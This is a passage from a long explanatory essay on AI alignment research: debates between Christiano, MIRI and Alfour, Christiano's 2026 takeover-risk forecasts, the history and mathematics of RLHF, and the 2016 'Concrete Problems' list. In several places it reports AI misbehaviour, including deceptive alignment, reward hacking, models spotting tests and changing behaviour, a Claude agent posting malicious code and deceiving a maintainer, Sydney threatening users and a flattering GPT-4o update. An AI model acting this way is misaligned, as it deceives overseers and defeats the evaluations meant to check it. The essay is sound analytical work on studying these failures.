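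One critic, who was more pessimistic than either side, expected the second outcome. The critic argued that competitive aligned systems almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so nobody is likely to prove them impossible, but that they might take much more time and money to build, for many messy reasons. A decade later, this looks like the better prediction.

MIRI's premise would be doubtful if opaque systems kept behaving well in situations very unlike their training, including ones where they could gain by misbehaving. Developers have settled on opaque systems anyway, so someone who shares MIRI's doubts now has more reason to argue for stopping development than for a different research programme. *The Problem* does call for an aggressive policy response.

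The two sides moved closer on one question. Christiano and MIRI both wanted to know how simple rules of reasoning could generalise from tasks with quick feedback to tasks without it, and Christiano mostly favoured using MIRI's kind of theory to find out. Humans already manage some tasks where they can't easily check whether an answer is good, as when astronomers make predictions about galaxies they will never visit. Overseeing a system that knows more than its overseer also lacks quick feedback, so even work on existing systems may eventually need such a theory.

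### Christiano and Alfour on what the laboratory can show

In December 2022, Christiano discussed these questions in a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Alfour expected systems to change abruptly between the laboratory and real use. He gave the example of researchers using interpretability tools, which read a network's internal workings, to look for a model's knowledge in its weights. A model in the real world could also take notes on the internet. It might store information in new ways that nobody had noticed and that the tools would miss.

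Christiano asked why such a change would come at about the same time as the danger. He said models seemed to change how they represent information all the time. He argued that if this happens often, researchers can study many cases, and if it happens only once, somebody should be able to say why and when. Alfour replied that the change needn't coincide with the danger, but only come too late for researchers to study it properly.

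Christiano thought researchers could "almost certainly" study reward hacking in the laboratory in advance. They could also measure whether their remedies worked, in a way that should carry over to preventing an AI coup. He was much less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a model earns high rewards during training only so that it can pursue other goals later. If this becomes a problem, he gave a better than 50% chance that researchers could study it in advance in the same sense. He accepted that the behaviour might not appear in the laboratory, and that a model which hides it in real use might be impossible to study there.

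Alfour then proposed a thought experiment. People and a supervising AI can judge plans that reach one day ahead, and they train a planning AI not to propose bad ones. The planning AI later learns to plan years ahead and proposes a plan whose harm appears only in the long run, and the supervisors approve it.

Christiano said the "magic" was in the step where the planner gains a new ability, because Alfour hadn't explained how that happens. In Christiano's scheme, the planner and the supervisor are parts of the same network and get the same data. If the planner learns something that helps it see years ahead, the supervisor should be able to use it too. He did see one serious gap, which he was researching. The planner might implicitly know what a plan would do, but the supervisor might not use that knowledge to answer questions.

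Observations could also count against the premises of these replies. The claim about reward hacking would be in doubt if a remedy worked well on several generations of models, then failed on the next with no earlier sign of weakness. The claim about supervisors would be in doubt if models' ability to produce plans improved much faster than the ability of equally capable models to judge them.

The Qwen Team caught reward hacking during training, which fits Christiano's view that researchers can study the problem early. The team's word-matching fix supports his claim about remedies less strongly.

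Alfour had also predicted that he would be very surprised if people built a general agent that could learn new things and act in the real world before somebody turned one into a catastrophe. Coding agents now act in the real world every day and no catastrophe has followed, which counts somewhat against his prediction. He could fairly reply that these agents still don't learn from the world in the way he had in mind.

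Christiano warned that if developers use human evaluators to train a model not to seize control, the training may work only while humans can judge what the model is doing. It would then fail only after the model passed human level, so ordinary tests on weaker models would not reveal the problem. This is especially hard to study in language models, because a model that learned from human writing may also have learned how closely humans can watch it.

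Alfour and Christiano also disagreed about what counts as the system. Alfour worried that a well-behaved model would become part of a larger system of tools and other models that nobody had aligned. Christiano agreed that human feedback and interpretability would not help much with that. But he thought the argument partly deferred the problem, because someone still had to explain why the first model would help build something dangerous if its supervisors were also judging how its plans would affect alignment.

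### Steinhardt's middle position

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, took a position between these views in a 2022 series of essays, *More Is Different for AI*. The title comes from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large collections of simple things can behave in new ways. One of Steinhardt's examples is uranium, which starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed densely together. Something similar had happened in AI with GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt although nobody had trained it specifically to do so.

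He therefore expected future systems to differ in kind from current ones, and thought most machine learning researchers undervalued thought experiments. For instance, he took deceptive alignment seriously before anyone had a clear example of it. A researcher who only extended current trends would have had little reason to look for it.

But Steinhardt also argued that experimental findings often generalise further than people expect, even across such changes. One case he cited was adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that people may not notice but that make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers reported them in 2013, in networks that are tiny by today's standards. Much larger networks have the same weakness, and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* still lists robustness to such attacks as an unsolved problem in 2026.

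Researchers can therefore use thought experiments and real experiments to check each other. A thought experiment describes a possible failure and how it could arise, and researchers look for that mechanism in existing models. If they find it, they can study when it appears and what makes it worse. If they don't, someone has to explain what current models lack. Steinhardt's view would be less plausible if important experimental results regularly reversed in larger models, or if models gained the abilities that a thought experiment required and the failure still never appeared.

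This seems the most sensible way to choose research, but it doesn't answer Soares. Findings that usually carry over are good enough for most of science, but Soares is worried about a single exception, and a good average is only weak evidence against one.

### What Christiano thinks in 2026

Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026, when he gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to the programme in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, the first lecture, on 9 November, was called "AI alignment: What's working and what's not". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

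He does think current methods achieve something. He discussed them on a podcast a week later, and the host's summary of his view (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) was that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the rest.

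Using several approaches together could work better than using any one alone. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But their failures probably wouldn't be independent. For example, methods that all rely on people recognising good behaviour could all fail when people can no longer recognise it.

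Christiano helped invent RLHF, and much of the lectures dealt with its limits. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". Training rewards a model for scoring well, which is not the same as teaching it to help. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation and then deceived the person who maintained the software.

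He had drawn a similar lesson in September, in a statement quoted at length in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026). He recalled an old worry that reinforcement learning might lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done, all in pursuit of goals related to reward. Recent incidents, he wrote, showed that this was more than a theoretical possibility.

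This partly supports what he told Alfour. Reward-driven misbehaviour did appear in systems too weak to take over, and researchers can study it, but they may not solve it in time. In the *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano cited the "continued difficulty of alignment" as one reason he now saw a meaningful risk of losing control very soon.

Testing has also run into problems. In 2022 he suggested that if a safety method depends on a model being unable to tell tests from real use, researchers should check whether the model can tell. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying in the third lecture that systems can detect when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they infer the evaluator wants. This supports his case for checking, and it is a problem for any method that depends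 on models not noticing tests.

Paul Christiano's picture of the danger has changed less than his forecast of when it will arrive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. On the podcast, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, and put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems in about a month were among the things that had changed his view.

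In the mid-2010s, Christiano's best guess was that people would learn to control AI without any special effort. In 2022 he still expected worrying evidence to give people some extra time, perhaps three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical bad case. By November 2026 he wanted developers to slow down immediately, before the evidence got worse, because they might not be able to slow down later.

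He has therefore moved closer to Alfour's view on whether there will be enough time, but his examples still support the view that researchers can see many of the problems early. In the lectures he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. At that speed, researchers who found a fault in one model might have only weeks to test a fix before the next model was ready.

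## Training from human feedback: how a research method became standard practice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best example of control research that changed how developers build AI. Researchers who worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals developed the modern version in 2017, using simulated robots and old video games. Five years later, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. RLHF is also the example critics most often give of capability spillover, where safety research makes AI systems more powerful or easier to sell.

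### How the method works

Training from human feedback starts with a person choosing the better of two outputs for the same request. Researchers ask for a choice because people are more consistent when they compare outputs than when they give absolute scores.

Training takes far more judgements than people could supply, so the next step is to build a reward model that predicts them. This is a neural network that takes in a request and an output and produces a single score, *r*. Researchers adjust it until the scores fit people's choices according to this formula:

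P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

When two outputs have equal scores, a person is equally likely to choose either. If one scores 1 higher than the other, the chance that a person prefers it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. On the usual chess scale, a difference of 1 would be about 174 points.

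Researchers fit the reward model by minimising its average loss. The loss on one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the output the person chose. If the model gave one output 73% and the person chose it, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose the other output, which had 27%, the loss is 1.31.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The model can therefore rank two bad answers correctly without its scores showing that both are bad.

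The formula also puts everyone's preferences on one scale. Suppose 73% of people want short answers and 27% want long ones. The reward model will score short answers about 1 higher, just as it would if each person chose short answers 73% of the time. Training then pushes the system towards short answers for everybody.

The last step is reinforcement learning on these scores. Developers subtract a penalty when the model drifts away from its starting point. For a request *x* and an output *y*, the full reward is

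R(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*))

Here ρ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model would produce *y*, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training produces it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely as at the start, the penalty is 2.3β. Without the penalty, the model can start producing outputs unlike any the reward model learned from, and the reward model will mistakenly give some of them high scores. Later experiments measured how quickly this over-optimisation occurs.

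If training worked perfectly, the model's final probabilities would be proportional to ρ(*y*|*x*) × e^(*r*/β). If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scored 1 higher, the higher-scoring one would end up 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. A developer who sets β low is therefore trusting the reward model a great deal.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this relationship in reverse. Since the final probabilities imply the scores, it replaces *r* in the preference formula with β log(π/ρ) and fits the language model directly to people's choices. This removes the need for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. In experiments on sentiment, summaries and short dialogues, the simpler method did as well as the old one or better.

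### From backflips to summaries

Christiano proposed training AI on human evaluations in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalled that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive for this to be practical. They therefore had no interest in the deeper problems that would appear if it worked. He wanted to show that the method was affordable so that people would start working on those problems.

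The method was only a beginning by Christiano's standard of scalability, because it has the same weakness as the reward button in his party-planning example. He hoped to fix this later with techniques in which AI systems help people judge, such as debate, where two systems argue in front of a human.

The 2017 paper, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave a safety motive in its introduction. Simple reward functions often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying people, and the paper connected this problem to recent concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. Christiano had considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

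The researchers hired contractors to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A comparison typically took three to five seconds. Meanwhile, the system kept training, and software kept refitting the reward model to the contractors' latest choices. The researchers trained several versions of the reward model and sent the contractors the pairs of clips for which those versions' predictions differed most.

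The system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons per task and without access to the true score. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, it learned a good deal on most of the seven games but failed to beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also needed only 900 comparisons and less than an hour to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score.

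Christiano and colleagues reduced the cost of human feedback until it was close to the cost of computing. An Atari run needed about $25 of computing, and 5,000 human comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They therefore concluded that making feedback even cheaper would bring little further benefit.

They also found a failure that became a lasting concern. In one set of tests, software replaced the human judges and chose whichever clip had the higher true score. When the researchers collected all of these comparisons at the beginning of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. The researchers concluded that people need to keep judging the system's behaviour as it changes.

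Christiano wanted to move to language models quickly, but a prototype in mid-2017 was too weak to be worth scaling up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018. That team wrote *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which described reward learning for language as a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks".

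The team trained a version of GPT-2, then OpenAI's language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. People picked the best of four continuations, and 5,000 such choices were enough to train the model. Labellers from the same pool then preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The team warned that this showed the model had learned to satisfy these labellers, but not that their judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

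The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 human judgements, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the text and skipped the preamble. People preferred these summaries to ones written by humans, but liked the first three sentences of the text even more. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Some labellers may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and with each other about 60% of the time.

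Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this partly by managing labellers better in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and told them regularly how they were doing. On a test set of two-way choices, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

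Researchers used 64,832 comparisons of summaries to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the advantage came from the longer summaries that models trained on feedback wrote. For a larger model, length explained about a third of the gap between training on feedback and imitation.

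Stiennon and colleagues said that longer-term worries about misaligned AI partly motivated their work. A summariser that makes things up does little harm, and people can usually spot the mistake, but the researchers expected mistakes to become subtler and more dangerous as AI improved. They also hoped others in machine learning would pay closer attention to whether training produced the behaviour people wanted.

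### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

By this point the method seemed ready for products, and some of Christiano's team began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models. This work became the job of a separate team led by Ryan Lowe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT.

OpenAI's customers were already paying to use GPT-3, which continued text without reliably doing what they asked. Given a request for a story about a frog, it might produce more requests for stories. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. They ranked four to nine outputs for each request, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the requests came from people trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website.

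Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias. When users asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did, because the team had trained it to put helpfulness first.

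The reinforcement learning used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The training also made the model worse at some standard language tests. The team called this an "alignment tax" and worried that a high tax would encourage people to use unaligned models. Mixing in some of the original pretraining greatly reduced the decline.

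Ouyang and colleagues defended the project much as Christiano had defended work on existing systems. They were improving current models to get clear evidence about which techniques worked and to keep pace with machine learning. They accepted that this did not directly address problems that only superhuman systems would have.

Anthropic was doing similar work at about the same time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported updating their models roughly every week with fresh human comparisons. In their experiments, the training improved results on almost all language tests rather than imposing an alignment tax. This made the method easier to adopt, but also harder to describe as purely a safety measure.

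OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in the data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies. The bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, according to a Reuters report quoted in the comments on Christiano's essay.

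### AI judges and written principles

Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Anthropic's researchers had replaced some of the human judges used in training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harm without human labels of which answers were harmful. Instead, people supplied about ten written principles and a few examples.

The researchers began with a model that tried to help with any request. If someone asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it suggested an app. They then told the model to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it. They repeated this with other principles and trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness,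 then used reinforcement learning as usual.

They gave four reasons for this. First, they wanted to find out whether AI could help supervise AI, which might be necessary once systems outperformed people. Second, a short list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels. Third, it can be changed without a new round of labelling. Fourth, Anthropic's contractors had previously rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation. The new assistant explained its objections, and contractors rated it less harmful than the older models at a given level of helpfulness.

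This was a step towards the scalable oversight that Christiano had wanted RLHF to lead to, but a small one, because people could still judge most of these answers themselves. The researchers acknowledged that they had picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that automating the judgements could hide how a system's values were decided.

By 2026 developers had replaced many more of the human judgements. A program can often check an answer in code or mathematics, so the reward can be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, with no model of anyone's preferences. The Qwen Team, for example, relied mostly on tests and a judging model. Anthropic now publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. The public can learn from these documents what behaviour each developer is aiming for, which they could not learn from a reward model's weights.

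Human comparisons play a smaller part in this kind of training. They are used mostly for questions that no program can settle because the answer depends on what people think, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable. Developers also need people to check the automatic judges, as Anthropic did in 2022 when it had contractors compare the finished models. Cursor trains its coding agent on whether users keep its edits, which lets it collect human judgements without asking anyone to rank anything.

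### What researchers and developers gained from each other

Control researchers gave developers a working method and many of the people who knew how to use it. John Schulman coauthored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and the InstructGPT paper in 2022, and OpenAI listed him first in the acknowledgements for ChatGPT. Amodei and Tom Brown, who coauthored the 2017 paper, also coauthored *Constitutional AI*. Irving moved to DeepMind. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike, another coauthor of the 2017 paper, took over his team.

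In return, researchers got large models to work on, money for labelling and requests from customers. These requests were unlike the academic datasets researchers had been using, so a researcher without access to a product could have spent years improving a model on the wrong tasks. Classification tasks and questions with definite answers made up only about 18% of requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When contractors compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on two large academic collections, they preferred InstructGPT nearly 80% of the time.

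Products also gave researchers failures to study. InstructGPT sometimes gave a long, hedged reply to a simple question, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. The team suspected this was because it had told labellers to reward humility. ChatGPT was wordy, which OpenAI blamed on over-optimisation and on trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough. The same weakness appeared in a more serious form in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

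These are mild versions of the reward-button problem, and researchers could study them in systems that were far from able to manipulate anyone on purpose. Christiano argued in 2023 that this was one of the main benefits of the work. It is hard to interest people in a speculative failure of RLHF before anyone has built it, and harder still when existing models have many ordinary faults that RLHF would fix.

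Some safety researchers drew the opposite lesson, worrying that RLHF hides problems by training models to avoid anything that looks bad, which leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately use a weak judge and have a stronger one check the results. He also doubted that visible faults would have pushed companies to find deeper solutions, because they had many other quick fixes. That seems reasonable given how developers have dealt with later faults, such as reward hacking in coding models. But his reply concerns what researchers can do, and is less reassuring about customers and executives who see only the polished version.

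### The dispute over speeding up AI

The more serious complaint is that RLHF made AI profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this argument in the comments on Christiano's essay in early 2023. He thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

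Christiano thought this greatly exaggerated the role of RLHF. In his view, ChatGPT caused a sensation because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training on well-written example conversations would have had a very similar effect. If ChatGPT had not made people aware of what models could do, GPT-4 probably would have.

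He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He separately estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, as Habryka thought, its share is four to eight weeks by his figures and half a week to two weeks by Christiano's. Their estimates differ by a factor of about four to eight, which isn't much for guesses this rough. The disagreement sounded larger because $10 billion is a large number. Habryka put total investment in AI that year at $200–500 billion, and once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was counting, he said he could probably accept an increase of 2–5%.

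The two men disagreed more sharply about whether imitation could have replaced RLHF. Christiano reported only modest differences between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. According to another commenter, OpenAI had trained the older model to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and the newer one with reinforcement learning against a reward model. If so, both learned from human ratings, and comparing them shows how much reinforcement learning added but leaves out most of what human feedback contributed.

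The InstructGPT experiments include a better test, which compared the final model with one of the same size that had only been trained to imitate the contractors' answers. Contractors preferred the final model about 73% of the time, which is a score difference of 1 in the preference formula. This counts against Christiano's claim that imitation works "nearly as well". But contractors preferred the final model to the original GPT-3 even more often, 85% of the time, so imitation alone would probably have produced a fairly good chatbot.

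Habryka's best evidence was Bing Chat, which Microsoft released in early 2023 and which sometimes insulted and threatened its users under the name Sydney. He relied on a guess by another forum member that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If the guess was right, the choice of training method determined whether a company could sell the product. The reply was that Microsoft had done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. One commenter suggested as a compromise that RLHF may add little to a model's best answers but do much more to prevent its worst ones, which matter a lot to a large company worried about its reputation.

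Christiano conceded more in an interview with Patel later that year, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He said that getting AI to do what people want is part of what makes the technology work, so alignment research contributes to every other harm that AI can do. He thought the attention ChatGPT attracted was probably bad on balance if one considered only how it accelerated AI. He was less sure that this attention was bad than that faster AI was bad in general, because the attention had also made governments start preparing. He still believed that alignment work reduced the risk of a takeover by much more than it increased that risk by speeding up AI.

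### Whether RLHF would have come anyway

Both sides' estimates depend on what would have happened if safety researchers had not worked on the method. Christiano said someone was always going to do it, and told Patel that his own contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration".

The 2017 paper listed a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and described its basic approach as following work from 2012 and 2014. The preference formula dates from 1952. By 2019, other groups were applying human feedback to translation and dialogue, and Ziegler and colleagues described a separate team that had trained a summariser in much the same way at the same time. Once companies were selling language models that ignored instructions, they had an obvious reason to look for a similar method.

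Habryka replied that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that DeepMind had introduced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, shortly before ChatGPT. Irving had moved to DeepMind by then, so Sparrow is not a clearly independent case. Christiano thought that Schulman, who wanted to build useful things, would have used RLHF or something equally good without encouragement. Habryka pointed out that Schulman was also motivated by safety.

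Another group would most likely have made the method work on large language models, probably within a few years of GPT-3, because the ingredients were public and the commercial reward was large. Habryka's evidence covers only two and a half years, when a capable team at OpenAI was already known to be working on the problem and others could wait for its results. Still, it suggests that the delay might have been longer than Christiano's confidence implies.

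If people would have developed RLHF anyway, critics can blame safety researchers for less harm, but the research also did less good. One commenter argued that this would make the research neutral at best. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that this is the main effect anything has in most of science and engineering. This is true, but then the value of the early work depends on what researchers did with the time they gained.

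Researchers made good use of some of the early work on RLHF. *Constitutional AI* kept the reward model and the reinforcement learning and changed only the source of some of the judgements, so Anthropic's researchers could not have written it in that form without the earlier papers. Plans for debate and similar methods came too early. Christiano had expected them to start giving interesting results on models roughly the size of the smaller GPT-3 versions, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Because of this error, he said, the most convincing argument against the impact of his work was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that worked with smaller models.

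## What became of other control problems posed in existing systems

RLHF reached products, so its history can't show how often control research gets that far. A fairer test is to take a list of problems that researchers drew up in advance and see what became of each one. Amodei and colleagues published such a list in 2016, with five problems they considered ready for experiments. They argued that people could discuss AI accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and their running example was an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

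Other researchers then built small artificial worlds to study these problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, is a set of simple games in which an agent moves around a grid of squares. SafeLife, from 2019, is a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and change by themselves. In Safety Gym, which OpenAI released the same year, simulated robots must reach a goal without running into hazards.

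| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Where researchers could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it | *AI Safety Gridworlds*, SafeLife |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that its camera no longer detects it | *AI Safety Gridworlds* |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone with the sweet wrappers, because it can rarely ask the owner | Pole-balancing tasks, Atari games |
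| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet | *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Safety Gym |
| Distribution shift | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office | *AI Safety Gridworlds* |

### Side effects and reward hacking

A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room has no reason to spare a vase in its path. Its designers could subtract points for breaking the vase, but they would have to do the same for everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore discussed a general penalty for changing the environment. In the simplest version, the robot's score is

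*R* − λ*d*(*s*, *s*₀)

Here *R* is the reward for the task, *d* measures the difference between the room's present state *s* and its original state *s*₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose breaking the vase adds 1 to *d*, and going around it reduces *R* by 0.5. The detour is then the better choice whenever λ is above 0.5.

Rooms also change without the robot's involvement, so this penalty would give the robot a reason to stop people from moving their own things. A better version compares the room with what it would have been like if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot already carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designers describe the room. For example, a spinning fan could count as constantly changing or as always the same.

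Another idea was to penalise influence, using an existing measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of influence, because the agent can either press it or not. The penalty could also reward the agent for smashing a vase now, since it would then be unable to smash the vase later.

Standard agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds* learned to earn the visible reward but failed the tasks where that reward omitted part of what the designers wanted, as expected, since nothing in the agents addressed the problem. Later methods did better. Inverse reward design, for example, treats the reward as an incomplete statement of the designers' wishes, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) took its partial success as a sign that practical progress was possible. The method in *Avoiding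 Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) accounts for what someone might later want to do in the same environment. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) moved this kind of research from small grids to SafeLife.

Researchers therefore had shared tests and could improve on each other's methods, which is much of what Christiano hoped to get from existing systems. But it is hard to find a leading AI product trained with one of these penalties. Coding agents can have side effects, and developers mostly limit these effects with instructions, permissions and isolated copies of the software.

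One likely reason is that language models changed the problem. An agent in a gridworld starts with no information about what people value, so the penalty has to supply all of it. A language model has learned from human writing that people don't like their vases broken. Developers still have to get the model to act accordingly, but they can do this partly with human feedback, without defining a "change to the environment".

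Reward hacking remained much closer to its 2016 description. In one of the original examples, a designer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards a cleaning robot for using it, so the robot pours bleach down the drain. In a real case, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

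Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures have general causes beyond the mistakes of individual designers. The Qwen Team's experience supports this, since its coding model found a way to cheat in a setting very different from that of an evolved circuit.

The 2016 paper also listed about ten possible remedies. Some resemble what developers do now, such as isolating the agent from whatever computes its reward, or combining several rewards so that the agent can't easily game them all. Another was to plant a weakness and see whether the agent exploits it. The paper warned that a capable agent might recognise such a "trip wire" and avoid it, which is similar to today's worry about models that recognise when they are being tested.

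Despite the resemblance, developers may have arrived at these remedies without the paper. Isolation is an old idea in computer security, and any engineer whose model was downloading the answers would think of cutting off its access. The paper probably had more influence on how people describe the problem. Developers now commonly call it reward hacking and look for it during training, which makes different teams' failures easier to compare.

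### Oversight, exploration and unfamiliar inputs

The discussion of scalable oversight led most directly to a product. Amodei and colleagues considered a robot whose real objective is how happy a user would be after inspecting its work for several hours, which nobody can do for every training example. They proposed experiments in which an agent sees its reward on only some attempts, perhaps a random 10%, and has to learn almost as quickly as if it saw the reward every time.

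"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested training a model to predict the rewards an agent doesn't see and letting the agent choose which attempts to ask about. It proposed trying this on simple control problems, then on Atari games, and eventually on tasks where a person supplied the rewards. A year later, Christiano, Amodei and others did much of this in the experiments that began modern RLHF.

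That let researchers do more with a small number of human judgements, but they still need separate experiments on work that people can't judge even after hours of inspection.

Of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", safe exploration already had the largest literature. An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, and some of them may do permanent damage. A little prior knowledge can help a lot. For example, someone who knows even a little about tigers can see that buying a book is a safer way to learn about them than buying a tiger. The paper also discusses letting a drone experiment freely only when it is high enough for somebody to rescue it, and programming a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground.

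Developers of coding agents mostly avoid the problem by letting the agent practise on copies of software, where mistakes do almost no harm. This sensible solution did not come from Safety Gym, since training in simulation was already common when the 2016 paper recommended it. The problem returns when a system learns from real use, as Cursor's agent does, although a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, unlike a crash caused by a self-driving car learning on public roads.

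To handle distribution shift, Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to notice unfamiliar inputs. They had seen speech recognisers trained on clear recordings make many mistakes on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. One statistical remedy gives more weight to training examples that are more common in use than in training. Each example gets the weight *p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*), where *p*\*(*x*) is how often the input *x* occurs in use and *p*₀(*x*) is how often it occurs in training.

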